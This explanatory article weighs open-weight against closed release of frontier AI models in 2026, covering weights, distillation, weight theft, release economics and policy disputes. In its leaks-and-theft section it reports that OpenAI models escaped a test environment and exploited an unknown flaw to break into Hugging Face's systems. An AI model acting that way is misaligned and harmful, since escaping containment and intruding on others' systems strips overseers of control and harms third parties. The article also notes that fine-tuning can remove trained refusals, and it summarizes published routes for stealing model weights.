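# Open and closed release of frontier AI models, and what the lag between them means for safety

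## What open and closed release mean

People can use a closed AI model only through the service of its developer or a licensed host, or the developer may keep it entirely in-house. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. At the end of 2026, the most capable models are closed, and open-weight models reach the same test scores some months later. This delay matters for safety because a company can monitor, limit or withdraw a dangerous ability while it exists only inside the company's own service. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model with that ability.

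### Weights and what a person can do with them

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. The weights are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them over trillions of fragments of text, each time slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The model's resulting abilities, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program, are stored in the weights. The software that runs the calculation is comparatively short, so anyone who has the weights has, for most practical purposes, the model.

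The files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Rounding them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A university, a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent enough servers to run the model. A hobbyist will usually use a smaller model or pay a hosting company to run the large one. Hobbyists who pay a host can switch to another, but otherwise have little more control than customers of a closed service.

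People who run the weights themselves can use the model privately, because their requests stay on their own machines. The operator of a hosted service receives every request and can log it, refuse it or close the account. People with the weights can also record the numbers in each layer as the model processes a text, alter some of them and see how the answer changes. Much research on the inner workings of models depends on this, and a hosted service usually returns only the answer. Users can also retrain the model on their own examples, which engineers call fine-tuning. Developers update and retire their hosted models, but a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as somebody stores it. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model in December, it said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data.

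Releasing the weights also weakens the developer's safeguards against misuse. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans are part of the developer's service, so they don't apply to copies of the model run elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes both weaknesses and adds that malicious users can train new harmful capabilities into the model.

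Zhang points out that while a model stays behind a service, its developer can update the filters, cut off a customer, or shut the system down. After publication the developer can do none of these things and cannot recall the copies, so it has to take any measures against misuse beforehand. Moonshot, for instance, removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems in one hard security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The difference is fairly modest, and a determined user might be able to restore some of the lost ability by fine-tuning.

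### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a range of arrangements, and five points along it cover most cases.

At the most closed end, a developer uses a model only internally. Examples are hard to name because developers don't have to announce these models. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions an unnamed research version of Claude that Anthropic appears to have kept in-house. That model took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, while a team of 1,000 agents running on the newer Fable 5.2 did it in 30 hours.

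Next comes access for selected partners. For example, organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, and Anthropic vets them first. OpenAI handles its GPT-6 Cyber model similarly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* suggests why, reporting that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

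A public service is open to anyone who accepts the terms and pays. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added. When a request triggers a safeguard, an older Claude model answers instead of Fable. The safety of a closed release can therefore depend heavily on what surrounds the model, since someone who obtained the weights would presumably have something closer to Mythos than to Fable.

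The fourth point is downloadable weights, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on October 23, then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as the company's flagship. The licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Such terms are common. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that licences for open-weight models vary and may restrict commercial use. These terms are unlikely to stop a criminal, though they do bind companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

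Zhang draws the critical boundary between a hosted service and downloadable weights, which developers can cross in only one direction. Moonshot released its model as a service and published the weights twelve days later. It cannot take those weights back, though it could choose not to publish the weights of its next model.

A fully open-source model comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to build something similar, as well as its weights. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published six models of this kind on September 3, 2026, under the name K2 Horizon. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, they came with training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The largest has 375 billion weights, less than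 a seventh of Kimi K3.1 Pro's total. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents another set from an American research institute, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights.

Releases as complete as these are rare. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in 2024 that requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none met that requirement. It made the comparison in August, before K2 Horizon came out. People in the industry regularly say "open-source" when they mean only that the weights are available. The distinction matters a good deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, since the answer may lie in the data. It matters much less for misuse, because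 someone can misuse a model with the weights alone.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first widely noticed decision to hold back a language model. It announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had thought the worry exaggerated. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the episode is of interest mainly because OpenAI released the model in stages and watched for harm in between.

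In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an online service, at first to people it admitted from a waiting list, and did not publish the model's weights. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could have run a model of 175 billion weights anyway, and a service would let the company respond if customers misused the model. Most leading American developers have since sold their strongest models this way.

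In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online for everyone. Any developer that shares weights with selected partners risks having the release become open without its consent. Meta published Llama 2 for general download that July, and later Llama models made the United States the early leader in open-weight models.

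Chinese developers then caught up. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, published R1 under a licence with almost no conditions. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it came only months after OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of that type. In August 2025 OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and watched what people did with it. With gpt-oss, it tried to find out in advance what the worst users could do. Zhang recounts that OpenAI tested how the model would hold up against deliberate tampering before releasing it.

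### Who leads at the end of 2026

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. On most broad tests, Anthropic's models are at the frontier. Raschka (2026) compared models on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

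Anthropic's lead over its closed rivals is narrower than this may suggest, and it depends on how it is measured. In late October, before Fable 5.2 was out, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its main index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held first place for a time in November until Fable 5.2 overtook it. Even after that, Google led on Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows Gemini models in the top three places for the week of November 16 to 22, with Fable 5.2 seventh. However, votes measure what people like, not what a model can do on a hard problem. All three companies are American and keep their strongest models closed.

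Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The strongest include Moonshot's Kimi series, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), which summarizes Mozilla's findings, ranks the French company Mistral lower. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, is the main American exception for now.

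An overall score hides a lot of variation between tests. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on one software engineering test, ahead of Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On a test of scientific work it scores 35.7, compared with 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon had its own model, Ergo, to sell, but reported that it scored only 21.3 on the science test.

### Two questions

Arguments about open and closed release often conflate predictions about which form of distribution will prevail for the most capable systems with judgments about which form would be safer.

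The prediction concerns the most capable systems, so the popularity of open models is a poor guide to whether it will come true. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many different models. The open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, but the best models were closed throughout. Companies were choosing cheaper models that were good enough, and they could keep doing so indefinitely even if the frontier stayed closed.

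Two statements in Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* show that the two questions can have different answers. Michael Stewart, of Microsoft's venture fund M12, expects that the model people use by default will one day be an open one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that people could misuse open models for cyber or biological attacks. Both could be right, because Stewart is making a forecast and Amodei is describing a danger. A public-health official could agree with both and go further than Stewart, expecting open-weight models to match the frontier because imitation takes fewer resources than invention. She could also think that this would make a man-made epidemic more likely. She would then answer "open" to the first question and "closed" to the second without contradicting herself.

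Three terms recur on both sides of the debate. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026. Oligarchical deployment means that a few companies or states hold the most capable systems and decide who may use them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. A slow takeoff lasts years and a fast one months or less, so a four-month lag could be a small part of the takeoff or nearly all of it.

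## Why advanced capabilities may spread openly

The companies with the strongest models keep them closed, but the capabilities can still spread. Ideas move between companies when researchers read each other's papers or change jobs. Weights can leak or be stolen. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's outputs, and once it has nearly caught up, it may gain more from releasing its weights openly than from selling access.

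Bergal (2020) gave an early version of the prediction in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bergal worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Large organizations made most of the progress at the time, but small teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. This pattern would last until AGI only if good ideas were scarcer than computing power, individuals had access to much more computing power, and organizations were bad at keeping secrets.

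The assumption about computing power has held up worst. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent together. Individuals aren't going to train anything comparable soon. Bergal's scenario needs many builders, but advanced capabilities can also spread if a single well-funded company gets close to the frontier and publishes its weights, because everybody else can then skip the training. The prediction therefore depends on whether at least one such company can keep up, and whether it will want to publish.

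### Papers and people

Machine learning developed as an academic field in which people published nearly everything. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, comes from a paper that Google researchers put online in 2017. Researchers like to get credit for their work, and published work helps them find their next job. Bergal therefore thought that a company that stopped publishing would find it harder to hire good people.

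The leading companies have become much more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and training data sources. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was delaying generative AI papers it considered strategically important by six months. Frontier companies still publish a good deal about safety, evaluation and scientific applications. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, for example, Dario Amodei cited research with AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open-weight models safer. A rival could learn from such work, but couldn't build a frontier model from it.

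Detailed papers on how to train a strong model now come mostly from companies behind the leaders. Epoch AI mentions two of DeepSeek's inventions. One reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and the other trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem. Both are public, so the leaders can use them too, and a company with ten times DeepSeek's computing power may benefit more from them than DeepSeek does.

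Secrecy also hasn't stopped rivals from working out what the leaders did. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's working from users and didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took roughly ten times as many. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Epoch AI suggests that these cases may resemble the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. A company that has seen o1 work can invest in reasoning models with much less risk than OpenAI took.

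Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral. But the job market generally favours the leading companies. By Epoch AI's estimate, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Bergal may well have been right that secrecy makes hiring harder, but a rich company can make up for it with money and computing power, so a poorer one has more reason to stay open. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a company loses little by publishing and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

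Knowing how a model was made doesn't remove the delay in matching it. Epoch AI points out that even a company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, the company must first find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could get the answers from papers and new recruits.

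### Leaks and theft

A leak can release a model's weights without any of this work. Within days of the Llama leak in March 2023, hobbyists had versions of the model running on laptops. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted the weights of a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids this risk, but intruders and its own staff can still take them.

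*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, software flaws and physical break-ins, and sets out five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that no AI company could reach it without years of work and help from government. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security to a standard that covered most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

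One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which is useful because the models are so large. Copying the 5.6 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro through a connection capped at 100 megabits per second would take more than five days, and a thief would have to go unnoticed throughout.

Attackers are getting better too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from their closed-off test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's systems. States are also interested in the people who run the industry. In November 2026, the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board reinstated him on November 23 while the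 investigation continued. Nobody has suggested that this case involved model weights, but intelligence services that care about the chips probably care about the models too.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run, study and fine-tune that model. But the weights don't come with the training data, training code, practice problems or records of failed experiments, so the thief can't simply go on to build the next version. The original developer will release a better model within months, so the stolen one soon falls behind. It might still help the thief's own researchers, as an assistant or a source of training data.

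Theft is also a doubtful route to open availability. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably want to keep it to itself. Disgruntled employees and activists are more likely to post the weights publicly, but they may find it harder to get past good security.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. In the original technical sense, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to the possible next words. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* traces this sense to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4% after "The capital of Australia is", the student learns both numbers. A company can easily do this with its own models, but closed services generally don't give customers the full probabilities.

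People now mostly use "distillation" for a simpler process, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers the term "training on synthetic data". In March 2023, a Stanford group used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, about 10 million tokens of text, to turn the smallest Llama into a passable chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of worked reasoning from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens.

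Training on worked solutions can improve a model far more than training on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on solutions written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, started at 0.76%. It rose to 3.43% after training on questions and bare answers, and to between 52% and 55% after training on full solutions, depending on which commercial model wrote them. On MATH, a harder test, bare answers raised the score from 1% to 11%, and full solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%. The near-zero starting scores suggest that part of the GSM8K gain came from learning to write out any working at all. Even after learning this, a model this small couldn't pick up much of the commercial models' ability on harder problems.

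Distillation became a political issue in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies used resellers who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

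Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges in the alleged campaigns to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, or to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax sought skill in programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee, according to Just Security.

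Anthropic identified the companies partly from account data that outsiders can't check, and it has an obvious interest in the matter. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published its report. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and to distillation by competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain because it had settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

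Even if the allegations are true, it is unclear how much distillation contributes to the followers' progress. Anthropic claimed that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Epoch AI estimated that when DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output, the gains on the MATH test were equivalent to using several orders of magnitude more computing power, but the gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were equivalent to using only a few times more. From broader evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation might reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold overall. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as though it had four tenths, a big improvement but still well short of parity.

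The amount of text involved also suggests that the answer varies by company. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, they would total a little over one billion tokens. That is enough to be useful, but distillation seems unlikely to be the main source of DeepSeek's abilities unless the company collected much more from OpenAI.

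Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, provides some indirect evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. British and American government institutes then tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models, with their filters switched off, averaged 76.2%. K3 was much closer to them on general tests. The Decoder suggests that one would expect this pattern from distillation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, leaving few such answers to copy.

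This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Moonshot may have removed cybersecurity data from K3's training, as it later did with K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, but also about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. No company blocks questions about furniture, so open-weight models can evidently fall further behind in an area for reasons unrelated to filters.

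Distillation has limits that even a determined follower can't get around. Smaller students retain less of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while a Qwen model with 32 billion weights distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Students also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs long training by trial and error, which its developer has to set up and pay for. A company also can't distil a model it can't access, so if the leaders kept their best systems for internal use or for selected partners, followers would have nothing new to copy.

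However, cutting off access to closed models might not change much. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology in China, expects this to be a temporary setback for some companies, worst for independent ones like Moonshot. Xiaomi and ByteDance, by contrast, have plenty of data from their own products. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that the best open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers. Once one company has distilled an ability from a closed model and released the resulting model's weights, others can learn it from that model instead of from Claude or GPT.

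Amodei wrote in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't let them match or pass it. If he is right, distillation supports the prediction that powerful models will become widely available, but not the stronger prediction that the most powerful models will.

### Why followers give their weights away

A company that has nearly caught up has a reason to release its model openly, because the second-best closed model is hard to sell. Customers with difficult problems will pay for the best model, and the rest will look for something cheap. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compares using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and estimates that alternatives can cost up to 50 times less. A free download can also attract users,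 outside developers and publicity that the company couldn't easily buy.

The release of R1 made DeepSeek, until then little known outside the industry, famous, and several Chinese competitors started publishing their weights afterwards. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it switched to open ones. Moonshot can still earn money while publishing its weights, both from its own service and from the agreements its licence requires of large hosting companies.

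Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is short of the computing power needed to serve millions of users. When it publishes the weights of a GLM model, hosting companies in America and Europe run the model on their own chips. Z.ai then reaches foreign users it might not have been able to serve itself, including businesses that would never send their data to a company in Beijing. But the host keeps most of the money, so this works best for a company that cares more about reach than immediate income.

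Nvidia, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, has simpler reasons for releasing them. It sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when there are more models and more companies running them. If a few closed developers did all the world's AI work, they could bargain hard over prices or switch to chips of their own design, as Google has largely done. Giving Nemotron away costs Nvidia little compared with what it might earn in hardware sales.

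A state can benefit in similar ways. Free models from its companies reduce what foreign rivals can charge, and they may become the standard on which other countries build. They also protect users if a foreign government cuts off a closed service. In the summer of 2026, for example, American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. China's government has reasons to favour open release, but it could also restrict it.

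The prediction comes true if just one capable follower releases its model openly. Suppose that five companies are close to the frontier and each has a 40% chance of releasing its next model openly. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. In practice their decisions are linked, because most of these companies are Chinese and a single order from Beijing could stop all the Chinese releases at once.

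Companies also change their minds about open release. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. By April 2026, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta would keep its next model closed, followed by reports that it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba had also started to lean towards closed releases. A follower has less reason to give its model away as the model improves, because a company that reaches the frontier has a model people will pay for. The leaders' reasons for staying closed would then apply to it as well.

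### The July 2026 letter

Governments could also try to stop open release. Kimi K3 alarmed Washington by nearly matching American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers and limits on the use of their models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as critical of open models. Two days later, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft opposed restrictions in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

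The signatories argue that open weights keep the market competitive, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared data for researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal measures against its unlawful use.

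Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed the letter at the start. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral and Hugging Face. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign, as expected for a letter about American leadership. Anthropic was the only frontier developer in the United States that declined to sign.

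Amodei explained why on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or hostile states. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales and large-scale distillation, which could slow the followers down without any rule about open weights.

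Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban, which seemed a real possibility after what had happened to Fable. A general American ban on open weights looks unlikely for now, because so many large companies oppose it and Anthropic isn't asking for one. But the signatories didn't promise to publish anything themselves, and two of them, Google and OpenAI, still keep their strongest models closed.

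## Why the most capable systems may stay with a few companies

Google and OpenAI could sign the July letter and still have good commercial reasons to keep their strongest models closed. A frontier model is expensive to develop, and its developer recovers the money by charging customers more than the model costs to run. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the same model and charge less. A company that publishes its best model may then be unable to pay for the next one, while a few closed developers use their income to pull further ahead. In any case, few organizations have the equipment and experience to build a frontier model, and governments may want a say in who uses one.

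### Recovering the cost of training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion creating a model and then $1 on computing for every million tokens it sells. If it charges $5 per million tokens, it keeps $4 and recovers the $1 billion after selling 250 trillion tokens. That takes five months if customers buy 50 trillion a month.

If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, a hosting company with the same $1 computing cost and no training bill can charge $1.20 and still make a profit. The developer must then charge about the same or lose its customers. With a margin of 20 cents, it must sell 5,000 trillion tokens to recover its training costs. Even if it kept every customer, this would take 100 months at the old rate of sales, and the model would be out of date long before then.

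Developers do better in real markets than in this example. Customers buy more when the price falls, and some prefer to buy from the company that made the model. The developer can also sell access before it publishes the model, as Moonshot did for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in the example, twelve days of sales at $5 would recover only about 8% of the cost, and usage would have to rise twentyfold to make up for the lower margin.

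Closed developers face a similar problem, because their customers can switch to another company's open-weight model. In the example, the closed developer needs five months to recover its costs. If a free model of similar ability appeared after four months, which was Epoch AI's figure for the average lag in May 2026, the developer would still be $200 million short. It would need to be selling a better model by then.

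Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will destroy the leaders' profit margins. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Kimi K3 may even score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests they selected. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it, which a rival doesn't get by matching Fable's test scores.

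So far the leading companies' revenue has kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August. Companies calculate annualized revenue by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned much less than that over the past twelve months. The figure is also an estimate of sales, not profit, and Anthropic spends heavily on computing.

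The costs are growing too. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of chips and energy for the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs cost almost fourteen times as much after three years. Data centres cost far more than any single training run. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans to spend $500 billion on them over four years, and a month later Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. Companies can scale back such plans if revenue is lower than expected.

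An open developer can try to recover its costs by charging hosts. Kimi K3's licence, like K3.1 Pro's, requires hosts with revenue above $20 million a year to make a deal with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff pay nothing, according to the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page.

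According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the three American companies earn from K3. Reuters cited unnamed sources, who said in August that the talks were at an early stage. In the invented example, a host that needs to keep $1.20 would have to charge customers $1.71 to give the developer a 30% share, or 51 cents. If hosts sold 50 trillion tokens a month on these terms, the developer would recover its $1 billion in a little over three years instead of more than eight. That is still a long time, given that Moonshot replaced K3 after about three months.

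Prices suggest the licence has some effect. Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 on July 27, the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million produced, though one day is too short for a price war. Hosts without such an obligation have behaved differently. BestHub, a website for software developers, says the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu sold cheap subscriptions for programming with open models, badly undercutting the companies that developed the models. It links this to some of those companies' decisions to tighten their licences.

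Collecting a licence fee also depends on courts and governments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. If he did, American cloud companies would probably have to stop paying Moonshot, although the weights would remain online.

### Building and running a frontier model

Even with a detailed paper to follow, a rival still has to acquire chips and make thousands of them work together for months. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, the system stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta's engineers had written software that saved the model's progress and restarted the work quickly, so they lost less than a tenth of the training time. A less experienced team with the same chips could lose much more time.

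Training data is harder to get than it used to be. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one follower works. Z.ai considers the supply of public text nearly exhausted, so it has one model write solutions and another look for faults in them. It runs any code to see whether it works, and people check samples of what remains.

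The company also needs reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark automatically. For example, a model might have to repair a large program over many steps and receive a reward at the end if the program passes its tests. Z.ai uses AI agents to turn jobs that take senior engineers several days into these environments. Other agents attempt each task to confirm that it can be solved and to look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The marking program must accept a known correct solution and reject an attempt that does nothing. Z.ai wants thousands of these environments and admits that people still do much of the work of building them.

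Practice environments seem to matter a lot, judging by Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model has the same design and number of weights as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai trained it for another month on longer tasks. In Z.ai's own test, the share of programming jobs it completed rose by more than half. Studying GLM-5.2's design would not have shown anyone how to get this improvement. But Z.ai needed only a month and has far less money than the leading American companies, so practice environments are a weaker barrier than chips.

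Running a model for millions of customers takes more engineering. Z.ai serves GLM-5.3-Flash from Chinese chips, which have too little memory for very long texts. Its engineers split the work of reading a request and writing the answer between separate groups of machines, and tripled the system's performance on the same hardware. They started from SGLang, a free program, and GLM-5.3 helped write the new code. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published a technical report and three of its training tools with K3. Engineering knowledge therefore spreads between companies, but it does little for a company that can't afford the chips.

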